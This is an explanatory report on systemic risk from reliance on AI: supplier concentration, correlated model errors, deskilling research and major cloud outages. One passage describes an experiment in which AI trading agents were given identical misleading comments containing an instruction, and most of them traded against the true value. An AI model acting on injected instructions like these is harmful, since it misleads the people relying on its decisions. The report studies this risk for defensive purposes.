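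| Layer | Published share | Equal suppliers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia has more than 80% of the accelerator market (MUFG) | 1.6 |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Five companies have 71% (Epoch AI) | 9.9 |
| Cloud and computing, British finance, 2026 | Three companies have 79% of relationships (凤凰网) | 4.8 |
| Models of all kinds, British finance, 2024 | Three companies have 44% of mentions (Bank of England) | 15.5 |
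| Language models, business spending, 2025 | Three companies have 88% (Menlo Ventures) | 3.6 |

### Why rival services can fail together

Even a market with many equal suppliers can have a shared layer, meaning a supplier or component that several rival services depend on. Suppose that three AI services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is about 32 seconds a year.

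Suppose part of each service's downtime comes from a shared layer, such as a network service, that fails 0.1% of the time and takes down all three. They will be down together for almost 9 hours a year, about a thousand times as long as if their failures were independent. Each service is still down only 1% of the time, so a customer couldn't detect the shared layer by comparing their total downtime. The customer would have to check whether outages at rival companies start at the same time.

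Adding more services barely helps in this example, because a fourth or a tenth would go down with the others. Making each service more reliable doesn't help much either, unless the improvement is in the shared layer. If the shared layer failed half as often, the hours when everything is down would fall by about half.

The same figures support having a backup. A firm with one AI service is without service for 88 hours a year. Adding a second that depends on the same shared layer cuts this to about 9.5 hours, of which 8.8 come from failures of the shared layer and the rest from separate failures that happen to overlap. The second service removes almost nine-tenths of the downtime, even though the firm's suppliers are far from independent. A third would remove only about another 40 minutes.

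A cloud company divides its data centres into regions, so two services that use the same company may share no equipment, and a fault in one region may leave the others running. Customers usually can't tell whether two services share equipment, because providers seldom publish a full list of what they depend on. Concentration figures for the cloud show where a shared layer could be, but a record of simultaneous outages is needed to show that it exists.

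### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Failures in shared equipment mainly make services unavailable, which users notice. Rival models could also fail together without users noticing if they tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or very similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture."

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, can leave society worse off even when the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. If two employers assess the same applicants separately, an applicant whom one undervalues may still impress the other. If both use the same ranking, an applicant it undervalues loses both jobs, and neither employer learns what it missed. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes a similar danger in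 insurance, where companies that reuse the same models come to depend on shared predictions. If one model underestimated the damage that hail does to a certain kind of roof, every insurer using it would charge too little for the same houses.

Researchers have tested whether models from different companies behave like one algorithm by comparing their errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same provider tended to share more errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models'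 mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Part of this agreement has innocent explanations. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who have never met make the same mistakes in exams. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both know the right answer will appear to share an error. Test questions also have a fixed list of options, whereas a support desk's AI system can go wrong in many more ways. We therefore can't assume that the 60% applies to everyday work.

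Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for shared behaviour in trading decisions instead. They gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model decided five times how much to buy or sell for each description, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the price gap, subtracted that response, and compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

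Pairs of more capable models had more similar leftovers. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, together with whether the two models had the same provider, explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs. When ratings from a public website where people vote on models' answers replaced the test score, the figure was 48%. In both cases capability was a strong predictor, and sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

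The evidence for a capability effect is stronger than the evidence against a provider effect. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider. Three pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable provider effect, and Kim and colleagues, who had many more pairs, did find one. The 21 pairs also provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them.

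Two capable models may also have similar leftovers because both are responding correctly to the same information, rather than making the same mistake. Trends and analysts' views are real information, and a sensible trader might respond to them. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any shared tendency matters for a market because it doesn't cancel out when many traders act on it.

### How much a second opinion is worth

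The correlation between models' errors determines how many independent opinions a group of models provides. If N models each have errors with variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.6σ². The average of N independent models would have variance σ²/N, so the five are equivalent to 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent models. At the same correlation, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2.

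Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of just under 0.5. The figure comes from seven models on one kind of task and would probably differ elsewhere. At a correlation of 0.2, five models would count as 2.8 independent ones.

Staff at the support desk can't read all 950 answers a day, so a manager might have a second provider's model answer the same cases and ask staff to review only those where the two disagree. Suppose each model gets 5% of cases wrong, about 48 a day. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only two or three cases a day. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong in about 25. When both models make the same mistake, staff don't review the case and the customer gets the wrong answer.

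The second model is still useful. With correlated errors, the two models disagree in about 45 cases a day because one of them is wrong, and in half of these the first model made the mistake. By reading those 45 answers, the staff can catch about 23 errors that they would otherwise have to find among 950 answers. A manager who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect to catch 45 and would think the desk far safer than it is.

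### When models read the same wrong information

Models can also fail together because people give them the same input. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Each simulation used one of three models for all its AI traders. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because their shared behaviour pushed it in the right direction.

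The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower one. When every trader was an AI system, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders. The share of trades in the right direction fell from 100% with a mixture of ordinary market comments to 68% for Google's Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

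Copies of one model reading identical comments will make similar errors, so this experiment can't show whether models from different providers would be misled by the same comments. The comments also included an instruction, so part of the result may come from the models following it rather than from poor judgement. Each condition had only three runs. But the set-up does show that AI users can depend on a shared source of information as well as a shared model. Ten banks could use ten different models and still be exposed to the same errors if all the models took their facts from one news feed.

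### Where users have real alternatives

Firms may be less dependent on a few AI providers than market shares suggest, partly because of open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters for anyone to download and run. A firm with its own copy can keep using it if the developer's service goes down or the developer retires the model, and no provider can change that copy without the firm's knowledge. The Financial Stability Board counted six open models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Google, among the top 25 on a public leaderboard in July 2025, but noted that closed models generally performed better and had more users.

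Open weights help more with outages than with shared errors. If a thousand firms download the same model and run it separately, no single server failure can stop them all, but every copy has the same flaws. A firm that rents computing power may still depend on one of the big cloud companies, and a firm that buys its own chips needs staff who can run them.

Even a single provider usually sells several models. If one starts giving worse answers, a customer can often switch to another under the same contract, but switching won't help if the fault is in something the models share, such as the login system. Some models are also sold by more than one cloud company. Businesses can buy access to Claude from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, so an outage on Anthropic's own service need not cut off every customer. Users would need to know which of these routes run on separate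 equipment.

Contracts with a second provider are a more general protection, and the Cambridge figures suggest that many financial firms already have the accounts they would need. But a second account is a fallback only if the firm has tested switching to it. A firm may use OpenAI's models for customer letters and Google's for searching documents without having tried to swap them. Its instructions and checks will suit the model it normally uses for each task, and its contract with the other provider may not cover the extra volume. In *Agents of Change* (2026), the trade association techUK calls on financial firms to keep investing in mapping their dependencies and planning substitutes. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that regulators assess in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. It also cautions that too many providers can make a firm's systems harder to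 manage.

Even an imperfect substitute can be very useful. Suppose the support desk's usual provider goes down and the desk moves its 950 daily cases to another model without adjusting the instructions for it. Even if that model got 8% of the cases wrong, only 26 bad answers a day would get past the staff, compared with 900 cases left undone if the desk had no substitute.

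## Does the ability to cope without AI shrink as people rely on it more?

A firm with no substitute for a failed AI system has to fall back on its own staff. The support desk's buffer of 50 cases a day depends on how many people it employs and how well they can still do the work without AI. People who compare AI dependence with leverage expect this buffer to shrink in quiet times, much as Minsky thought that the safety margins of borrowers and lenders shrink in calm periods. Meng has built an economic model of how the buffer could shrink. Several research groups have tested what people can do after losing access to AI, but their results support the model only in part, and almost none come from studies of whole organisations.

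### Skill as collateral

Meng describes each person with two quantities. Skill, k, is the ability to do, check and correct work without AI. Debt, b, is the accumulated AI-assisted work that the person could not reproduce or check alone. In each period, the person chooses what share of demanding steps to hand over to AI, a, and how much to practice without it, x.

In normal times, a person's output is

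k × G(a, q)

where q is the quality of the AI. G equals 1 for someone who doesn't use AI. It rises with a, though by less and less. Because AI multiplies skill, someone with a skill of 10 and a G of 3 produces 30, while someone with a skill of 5 who uses AI in the same way produces only 15. Skill therefore works like collateral, since people who have more of it can get more out of AI.

In bad times, the AI is down, gives wrong answers or meets a task that is beyond it. Output is then

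k × G(a, s × q) − κ × z × b

where s is a fraction that lowers the AI's quality, z is the severity of the shock and κ is the cost of each unit of debt that the shock exposes. Suppose G falls from 3 to 1.5, and κ and z are both 1. The person with a skill of 10 produces 15 if they have no debt. With a debt of 8, they produce 7, which is less than the 10 they could have managed if they had never used AI.

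Skill and debt change from one period to the next as follows:

next k = (1 − δ) × k + ℓ(1 − a) + ν × x

next b = (1 + r) × b + d(a) − ρ × x

A share δ of skill fades each period. People regain some skill, ℓ(1 − a), by doing the remaining steps themselves, where a is the share of steps they hand to AI. This learning stops if they hand over everything. Debt grows at the rate r because someone who skipped the basics finds later material harder to learn and check. The term d(a) adds new debt, and it rises faster at higher values of a. Practice raises skill at the rate ν and reduces debt at the rate ρ.

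Leverage in this model, Ω, is total debt divided by total skill, which corresponds to a bank's debts divided by its own funds. Meng's quantities have no natural units, so an Ω of 1 is not comparable with the support desk's ratio of 19.

### How calm raises the danger

Meng makes the probability of a crisis in any period depend on leverage and on how concentrated the supply of AI is:

Π = 1 − exp(−λMΩ^γ)

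M is the HHI of the market for AI systems, and λ and γ determine how quickly the danger grows. With λ = 1, γ = 2 and M = 0.3, the HHI in the four-supplier example, raising Ω from 0.5 to 1 increases the probability of a crisis from 7% to 26%. If the market were half as concentrated, the probability at Ω = 1 would be 14%.

Users in the model can't see Ω. They judge the risk by whether there has been a crisis lately:

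next perceived risk = (1 − θ) × perceived risk + θ × C

C is 1 if a crisis happened in the period and 0 if not. With θ = 0.1, perceived risk falls by a tenth in each period without a crisis. As users feel safer, they hand over more steps, which slows their learning and adds to their debt, so the real risk rises.

Meng's simulations use the figures above and also assume that skill fades by 4% a period, debt grows by 10%, and users initially think a crisis has a 30% chance. Leaving out practice, learning and new debt, Ω grows by a factor of 1.10/0.96, or about 15%, each period.

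| Quiet periods so far | Ω | Perceived risk | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.49 | 13% | 48% |

Users start out too cautious, but after eight quiet periods they think the chance of a crisis is about one in eight when it is nearly one in two. However, such a long calm becomes unlikely as the real risk grows, and in this example the chance of eight periods without a crisis is only about 15%. Meng's own simulation assumes 80 periods without one.

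### More AI after a failure

Meng shows why people may rely on AI more after a failure instead of rebuilding their skills. Suppose a worker has to produce 30 to keep a job, and has been doing so with a skill of 10 and a G of 3. If the worker's skill has slipped to 9, G has to rise to 3.33, so the worker hands more steps to AI. Practice would also help, but only from the next period, which is too late for the current target. In the model, people react this way whenever meeting today's target is worth more to them than the future skill they give up and the debt they add. Leverage then keeps growing after the crisis, so the next one does at least as much harm.

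A manager at the support desk could face the same choice after a week of bad answers. Hiring and training more checkers takes months, while a second AI system that checks the first could start the next day. Adding the second system may be reasonable, because it can help staff find wrong answers even when the two systems share some errors. Meng's conclusion holds if the extra AI replaces human effort without improving the checking. Meng's model also leaves out other responses, such as accepting less work for a while or hiring temporary staff.

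### The costs to others and the tax

According to Meng, people who rely on AI harm others in three ways, and they ignore these harms when they decide how much to use it. They raise the chance of a crisis that would hurt everyone. They also reduce the number of people who can catch AI's mistakes, a skill that benefits many people they never meet. And when they produce more with AI, they raise the standard by which employers judge others, who then have to use more AI to keep up.

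The remedy in the model is a tax on handing work to AI, equal to the sum of these costs:

tax = β × Π′(Ω) × Ω′(A) × L + β × (μ_P − μ_D) × ℓ′(1 − A) + χ × K × G′(A)

A is the average share of steps that people hand over, K is their average skill, and β is the weight they put on the future. A prime (′) means the change caused by a small increase. L is the loss in a crisis, μ_P − μ_D is the difference between the value of a unit of skill to society and its value to the person who has it, and χ is the penalty for falling behind others.

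With the figures above, if a crisis would cost 1,000, extra use of AI that raises Ω by 0.01 adds about 2.8 to the expected loss when Ω is 0.5, and about 4.4 when Ω is 1. The tax should therefore rise as leverage builds up, including in long calm periods when users see no reason for it. It should also be higher when fewer companies supply AI.

A government would struggle to set this tax because nobody measures Ω. Meng suggests approximating it with AI's share of activity. That would also tax people who use AI as a tutor, even though tutoring reduces debt in the model. Part of the supposed harm from having to keep up may also be ordinary competition, which is hard on slower workers but gives customers more for their money.

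### How much of the model to believe

The users in Meng's model learn only from past crises. Meng concedes that people who understood how reliance raises the risk wouldn't necessarily feel safer after a quiet period. Real users can also read about failures at other firms, notice near misses and test their fallback. Meng's model therefore predicts a gap between perceived and real risk for users who don't do these things, and it is unclear how many there are.

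The rise in leverage also follows largely from Meng's assumptions. Meng assumes that debt compounds faster than skill fades, and leaves practice out of the proof that leverage rises in quiet times, even though people in the model choose to practise. Elsewhere in the paper, Meng shows that because AI multiplies skill, people whose skills have faded gain less from AI and should use it less. The proof that use keeps rising doesn't include this effect, which would limit the build-up if it were strong enough.

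In the model, AI gets worse as people use it more, because AI-generated text fills the training data and too few people can correct errors. With the value Meng uses in the simulations, raising Ω from 0.5 to 1 would cut the AI's quality from 77% to 63% of its potential. In practice, AI models have kept improving while their use has spread. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) compared AI with human experts on general knowledge, coding, medical and law exams. On average, GPT-3.5 achieved 57% of the experts' score in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 achieved 96% in April 2025.

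Dropping this assumption doesn't make users safe, because they are tempted to hand over more as AI improves. But it reveals a larger gap in the model, whose crisis probability depends on leverage and concentration but not on how often the AI fails. In the model, an AI that is almost never wrong is therefore as dangerous as one that is always wrong, if Ω is the same. For the support desk, by contrast, a ratio of 19 is harmless as long as the error rate stays below 5.3%, so better AI gives the desk a larger margin of safety.

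Meng hasn't fitted the model to any data and calls the size of the effect an open question. The paper starts from two experiments. In one, professionals with AI finished writing tasks 37% faster. In the other, consultants who used AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's abilities. Both measured how people performed with AI, so they can't show that anyone lost skill, which researchers would have to test by taking the AI away.

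### Would occasional outages keep people in practice?

Park and colleagues also use a model, but a simpler one, with no beliefs and no debt. It has human skill H, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share D of work that people hand over to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People learn at rate α from the work they still do, and forget at rate β in proportion to the work they hand over. They hand over more when the AI's ability K exceeds their own, and when others hand over more (D̄ is the average share of work handed over). The small number ε lets people with no skill learn something.

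Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps and found that a slightly better AI could lead to a much less skilled population. Human skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but dropped to 0.59 at an ability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that richer food supplies can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

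They then made the AI unavailable some of the time. At an ability of 0.90, skill settled at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable in a quarter of the steps, which is 2.7 times as much. Planned practice had a similar effect. When people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, skill settled at 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule. (That baseline is higher because these simulations already included failures 5% of the time.)

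Even after the 2.7-fold gain, people have only about a third of full skill. Real outages are also far too rare to produce that gain, since the AI would have to be down a quarter of the time, or six hours a day. In the simulations, 5% downtime raised skill only from 0.127 to 0.16. If the model is right, firms would have to schedule practice without AI, because outages won't provide enough of it.

Park and colleagues' model may well be wrong. They say the data support the rates at which skills fade but not the sudden threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Even the rates are weakly supported, because each comes from a single number. For pilots, they took a study in which 38% failed basic tests of awareness after long use of autopilot, and treated this as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years. The model also fit school mathematics scores in 15 countries well with few parameters. But they used internet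 adoption as a stand-in for the work people hand over, so the fit tests only the equation for skill, while the threshold comes from combining both equations. Internet adoption is also a poor substitute for AI use.

The model also assumes that learning is proportional to H + ε, where H is skill and ε is only 0.01. This makes recovery very hard, because people who have lost nearly all their skill learn almost nothing from practice. But schools and apprenticeships regularly teach people who start with no skill. When Park and colleagues raised ε to 0.25, recovery was 2.8 times as fast.

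### Doctors before and after AI

The best test of the leverage claim would follow people who already have a skill as they gain and then lose access to AI. Researchers have done this with doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

The most worrying result comes from a study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The share in which the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. According to the review, a simple before-and-after comparison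 can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients or the time of year.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors had neither gained nor lost skill from using AI.

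The two results are less contradictory than they look. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so they rule out a loss as large as the Polish average but not a somewhat smaller one. The studies also counted different kinds of growth. AI made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

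In both countries, the AI only flagged things for doctors, who still handled the camera and made the decisions. Staff who stop doing a task altogether may lose more skill. But the Norwegian result matters for the enrichment paradox, because Park and colleagues took their rate of forgetting in medicine from the Polish study alone.

### Learning with AI

Most other experiments test whether people who learn with AI can later do the work alone. This also matters for a firm's buffer, because today's beginners will replace the current checkers.

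Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people, most of whom solved fraction problems. In the first trial, one group worked through 12 problems with an AI assistant that had been given the answers, then lost it without warning for three more. They solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who never had AI. Part of this gap was an artefact of excluding people who couldn't solve the early problems, since weak participants could pass that test with AI. A second trial tested people before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the others.

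How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody earned more for correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. A 15-minute session of fractions problems can show that adults try less hard straight after using AI, but it is weak evidence that they have lost a skill.

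*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite in an experiment with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test that everyone took without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later gain just missed statistical significance. Breaches of the rules on the day may account for about a fifth of the earlier gain. Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays on the day, but had lost that advantage a week later. Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other experiments and found a modest gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

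In a field experiment in Turkish high schools by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews much of this work, concludes that such results alone don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It also describes a study closer to what a checker does, in which people spent several weeks judging whether claims were true. AI helped them at the time, but their accuracy on new claims straight after using it declined from week to week.

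Programming has more studies than most fields. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners from schools and universities. Students who had learned with AI did much better than others when they could use it in the exam. When they couldn't, the average difference was close to zero and slightly negative (−0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.36 to 0.24). Learning with AI therefore had no clear effect on unaided skill, though a moderate loss is possible. Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies of experienced programmers who adopt AI, the group that matters most for a software company's ability to cope without it.

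Some of these losses would be hard for a manager to see. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 people, those who used AI scored 0.89 on a coding task and those without it scored 0.69. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. People who forget their code may still be able to fix it, but a manager who saw only the scores wouldn't know they had forgotten it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles, where people's results with AI overstated how well they did without it. Once it was gone, they solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked for help, though those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. Both results still fit Meng's idea that debt is invisible until something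 goes wrong.

### Who loses most?

Meng predicts that because skilled people gain most from AI, they will use it most, lose skill fastest and possibly end up below people who started with less skill. Meng accepts that this would not happen if AI helped less skilled people more, and the evidence so far goes against the prediction. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had made the teams for leading contests that ban AI. The data can't show that AI caused the slower improvement, and people who lost skill to AI may not have made the teams.

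An experiment with patent lawyers found a similar split. According to its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and senior lawyers drafted and criticised parts of patents with and without AI, then did so again three months later. Raters scored the work without knowing which of it was done with AI. Contractor and Reyes report that senior lawyers worked better without AI after having used it, but junior lawyers did not. They also cite evidence from customer-support agents that is consistent with people learning from AI as they work.

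If this pattern holds more widely, a firm's experienced staff could still cope well without AI for years, and the firm would become vulnerable when they retire. This process would be slower than the one Meng describes and harder to detect in an experiment that lasts a few weeks.

### Organisations can lose capacity when nobody loses skill

An organisation's ability to work without AI depends on how many skilled people it has as well as how skilled they are. The support desk's five employees can each redo ten cases a day. If their skill fell by 21%, as much as in the Polish study, they could redo about 40 cases between them, and the reliance ratio would rise from 19 to 24. If two of the five left instead and the others kept all their skill, the desk could redo 30 cases and the ratio would be 32. Losing a few employees can therefore reduce this ability more than the largest loss of skill that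 researchers have found among experienced doctors.

Firms can also lose capacity by not hiring. In Park and colleagues' simulations, 2% of people leave at each step, and newcomers arrive with the average skill of those who remain, so each generation starts with less skill. This is an assumption, but it could happen in practice. If a law firm gives its simple drafting to AI, its junior lawyers may never do the work that its senior lawyers learned from. The people who could have taught them may also leave.

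Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly expect their abilities to return when they withdraw an AI system. Skilled staff may have left, taking unwritten knowledge with them, and those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgement. Procedures may still assume that the system exists. Frimpong calls what is missing "capability debris", but has little direct evidence of it. One of the paper's two cases is a tool for rating job applicants that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and then abandoned. There is no independent account of how the company's recruiters worked afterwards. The other case is a Dutch system that wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. It shows that harm can outlast a system, but not that officials had lost the ability to do the work themselves.

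Better AI could make such losses matter less, just as few people worry that calculators have made us worse at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that calculators are different because they are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill. Language models still make mistakes, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, the same skills they need to notice those mistakes. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it weakens as models become more reliable.

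Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to classify 1,339 reported incidents from 2015 to 2025 by whether people had relied on AI without enough checking. The number of such cases grew as AI spread, but their share of all reported incidents stayed fairly steady. That doesn't suggest that people have become more careless, although reported incidents are a small and uneven sample of what goes wrong.

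Researchers would have to count the people who can still do the work without AI, and measure how long they take, every year to find out whether organisations' buffers are shrinking. Airlines are better placed to do this because pilots regularly fly in simulators, and the American aviation regulator recommends that they fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. Most firms that use AI have no comparable test, so they may first learn the size of their buffer during an outage.

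## How did single faults spread in the big cloud and software outages?

Since 2024, several outages have disrupted airlines, banks and AI services around the world, and the companies at fault have published detailed accounts of how each began and spread.

People call nearly all of these outages cascades, but the word covers three kinds of failure. In a common-mode failure, one service stops and everyone who uses it loses it at once. In a chain of dependence, one service fails, then the services that need it fail, then the services that need those. In an overload, a surge of retried, delayed or redirected requests swamps equipment that would otherwise work. Overload is the closest match to forced selling, because the damage comes from reactions to the fault. Most of the big outages involved more than one kind.

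### One file on eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs at the core of Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file of instructions for recognising a new type of attack. More than 8 million Windows computers then crashed, restarted and crashed again, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A feature added in February had 21 fields to compare, but the software supplied values for only 20. In tests, and in the first files that used the feature, the 21st field was set to accept anything, so the software never had to read a 21st value. One of the July instructions required a particular value in that field. The software read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the file because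 it was also written for 21 values.

Each computer got the bad file directly from CrowdStrike, and no computer's crash caused another's, so this was a common-mode failure. Computers running Linux or macOS don't use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Servers that run large AI models generally use Linux, so most of them were unaffected.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashed on starting up often couldn't download the replacement. Technicians had to start many machines in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

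Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 followed a similar pattern, but it also hit AI services. Cloudflare's network sits between millions of websites and their visitors, carrying traffic and filtering out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a change in database permissions, which made a routine query return duplicate entries. The results went into a file that helps Cloudflare spot automated visitors. The file normally has about 60 entries, and Cloudflare's traffic software could handle 200. The new version exceeded that limit, and the software failed across the network. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), an independent account by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, confirms that many services were returning errors within minutes.

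ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users, although neither model had failed. Both services relied on the same infrastructure, so a customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

Cloudflare's engineers took much longer to find the fault than to fix it. Their systems rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database produced the bad version. As a result, the network failed, recovered and failed again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down by coincidence. They had a good file in place at 14:30, about three hours after customers first saw errors.

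The same bad file caused an outage for some customers and a silent failure for those on an older version of the traffic software. The older version showed no errors but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks a likely bot, so any customer whose rules blocked bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

### From Google to Cloudflare's AI service

Five months earlier, a fault at Google had also disrupted Cloudflare. Google's cloud checks each request against the customer's permissions and usage limits. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a new check on 29 May 2025. The code had a bug that had no effect until 12 June, when a new policy with blank fields triggered it. Google copies such policies worldwide within seconds, so the checking program crashed in every region. Engineers identified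 the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40.

By then the fault had reached other companies. Many Cloudflare products need its storage service, Workers KV, for settings and logins, and Workers KV kept part of the master copy of its data with an outside cloud company. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) doesn't name that company, but ThousandEyes describes the Cloudflare outage as one of the "ripple effects" of Google's.

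About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed. Workers AI, which runs AI models for Cloudflare's customers, needs Workers KV to route requests, so every request to it failed for the full 2 hours and 28 minutes of the outage. AutoRAG, a tool for searching documents with AI, needs Workers AI and stopped as well. As in Allen and Gale's ring of banks, the damage didn't shrink as it spread. Anyone whose document search broke was four steps away from Google's blank fields and may have had no contract with Google.

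Developers use AI Gateway to reach models from several providers. Its error rate peaked at 97%, so the failure of a single routing service could have cut a firm off from nearly all its providers.

Some of Cloudflare's services stopped by design. Its login service refuses everyone when it can't check who they are, so it rejected every identity-based login. Engineers kept letting ordinary visitors through by switching off part of another security check, which made it possible to reuse tokens that should work only once. Google plans a similar tradeoff and will let requests through when its own check fails. Dropping a check can stop a failure from spreading, but errors the check would have caught then get through unnoticed.

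Workers KV had also lost some of its protection shortly before the outage. Cloudflare had removed one of its storage providers while rebuilding the service, partly to keep copies of the data consistent. This is a small example of a buffer shrinking while all was well, though the cause was an engineering project, not complacency. Cloudflare has since redesigned the service, as Robinson and Trautmann describe in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*.

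### Why testing missed the faults

Google had released its new code one region at a time to catch bugs before they could do much harm, but the policy that triggered the bug went everywhere in seconds. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare also sent out their bad files without a gradual release, though CrowdStrike has since introduced one. In all three cases, the trigger was data that looked too minor to need the precautions companies take with code.

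CrowdStrike's miscount had also been in place for about five months before it did any harm, and Google's bug for two weeks. A clean record before the outages did not show that either company's systems were safe, and Gai and Kapadia gave the same warning about banks.

### Why the outages outlasted the faults

In each of these outages, engineers dealt with the original fault well before service returned to normal. The table also includes the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

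| Outage | Original fault fixed after | Service back after | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 10 days | Repairs by hand |
| Google, June 2025 | 40 minutes | Up to 2 h 40 min | Overload on restarting |
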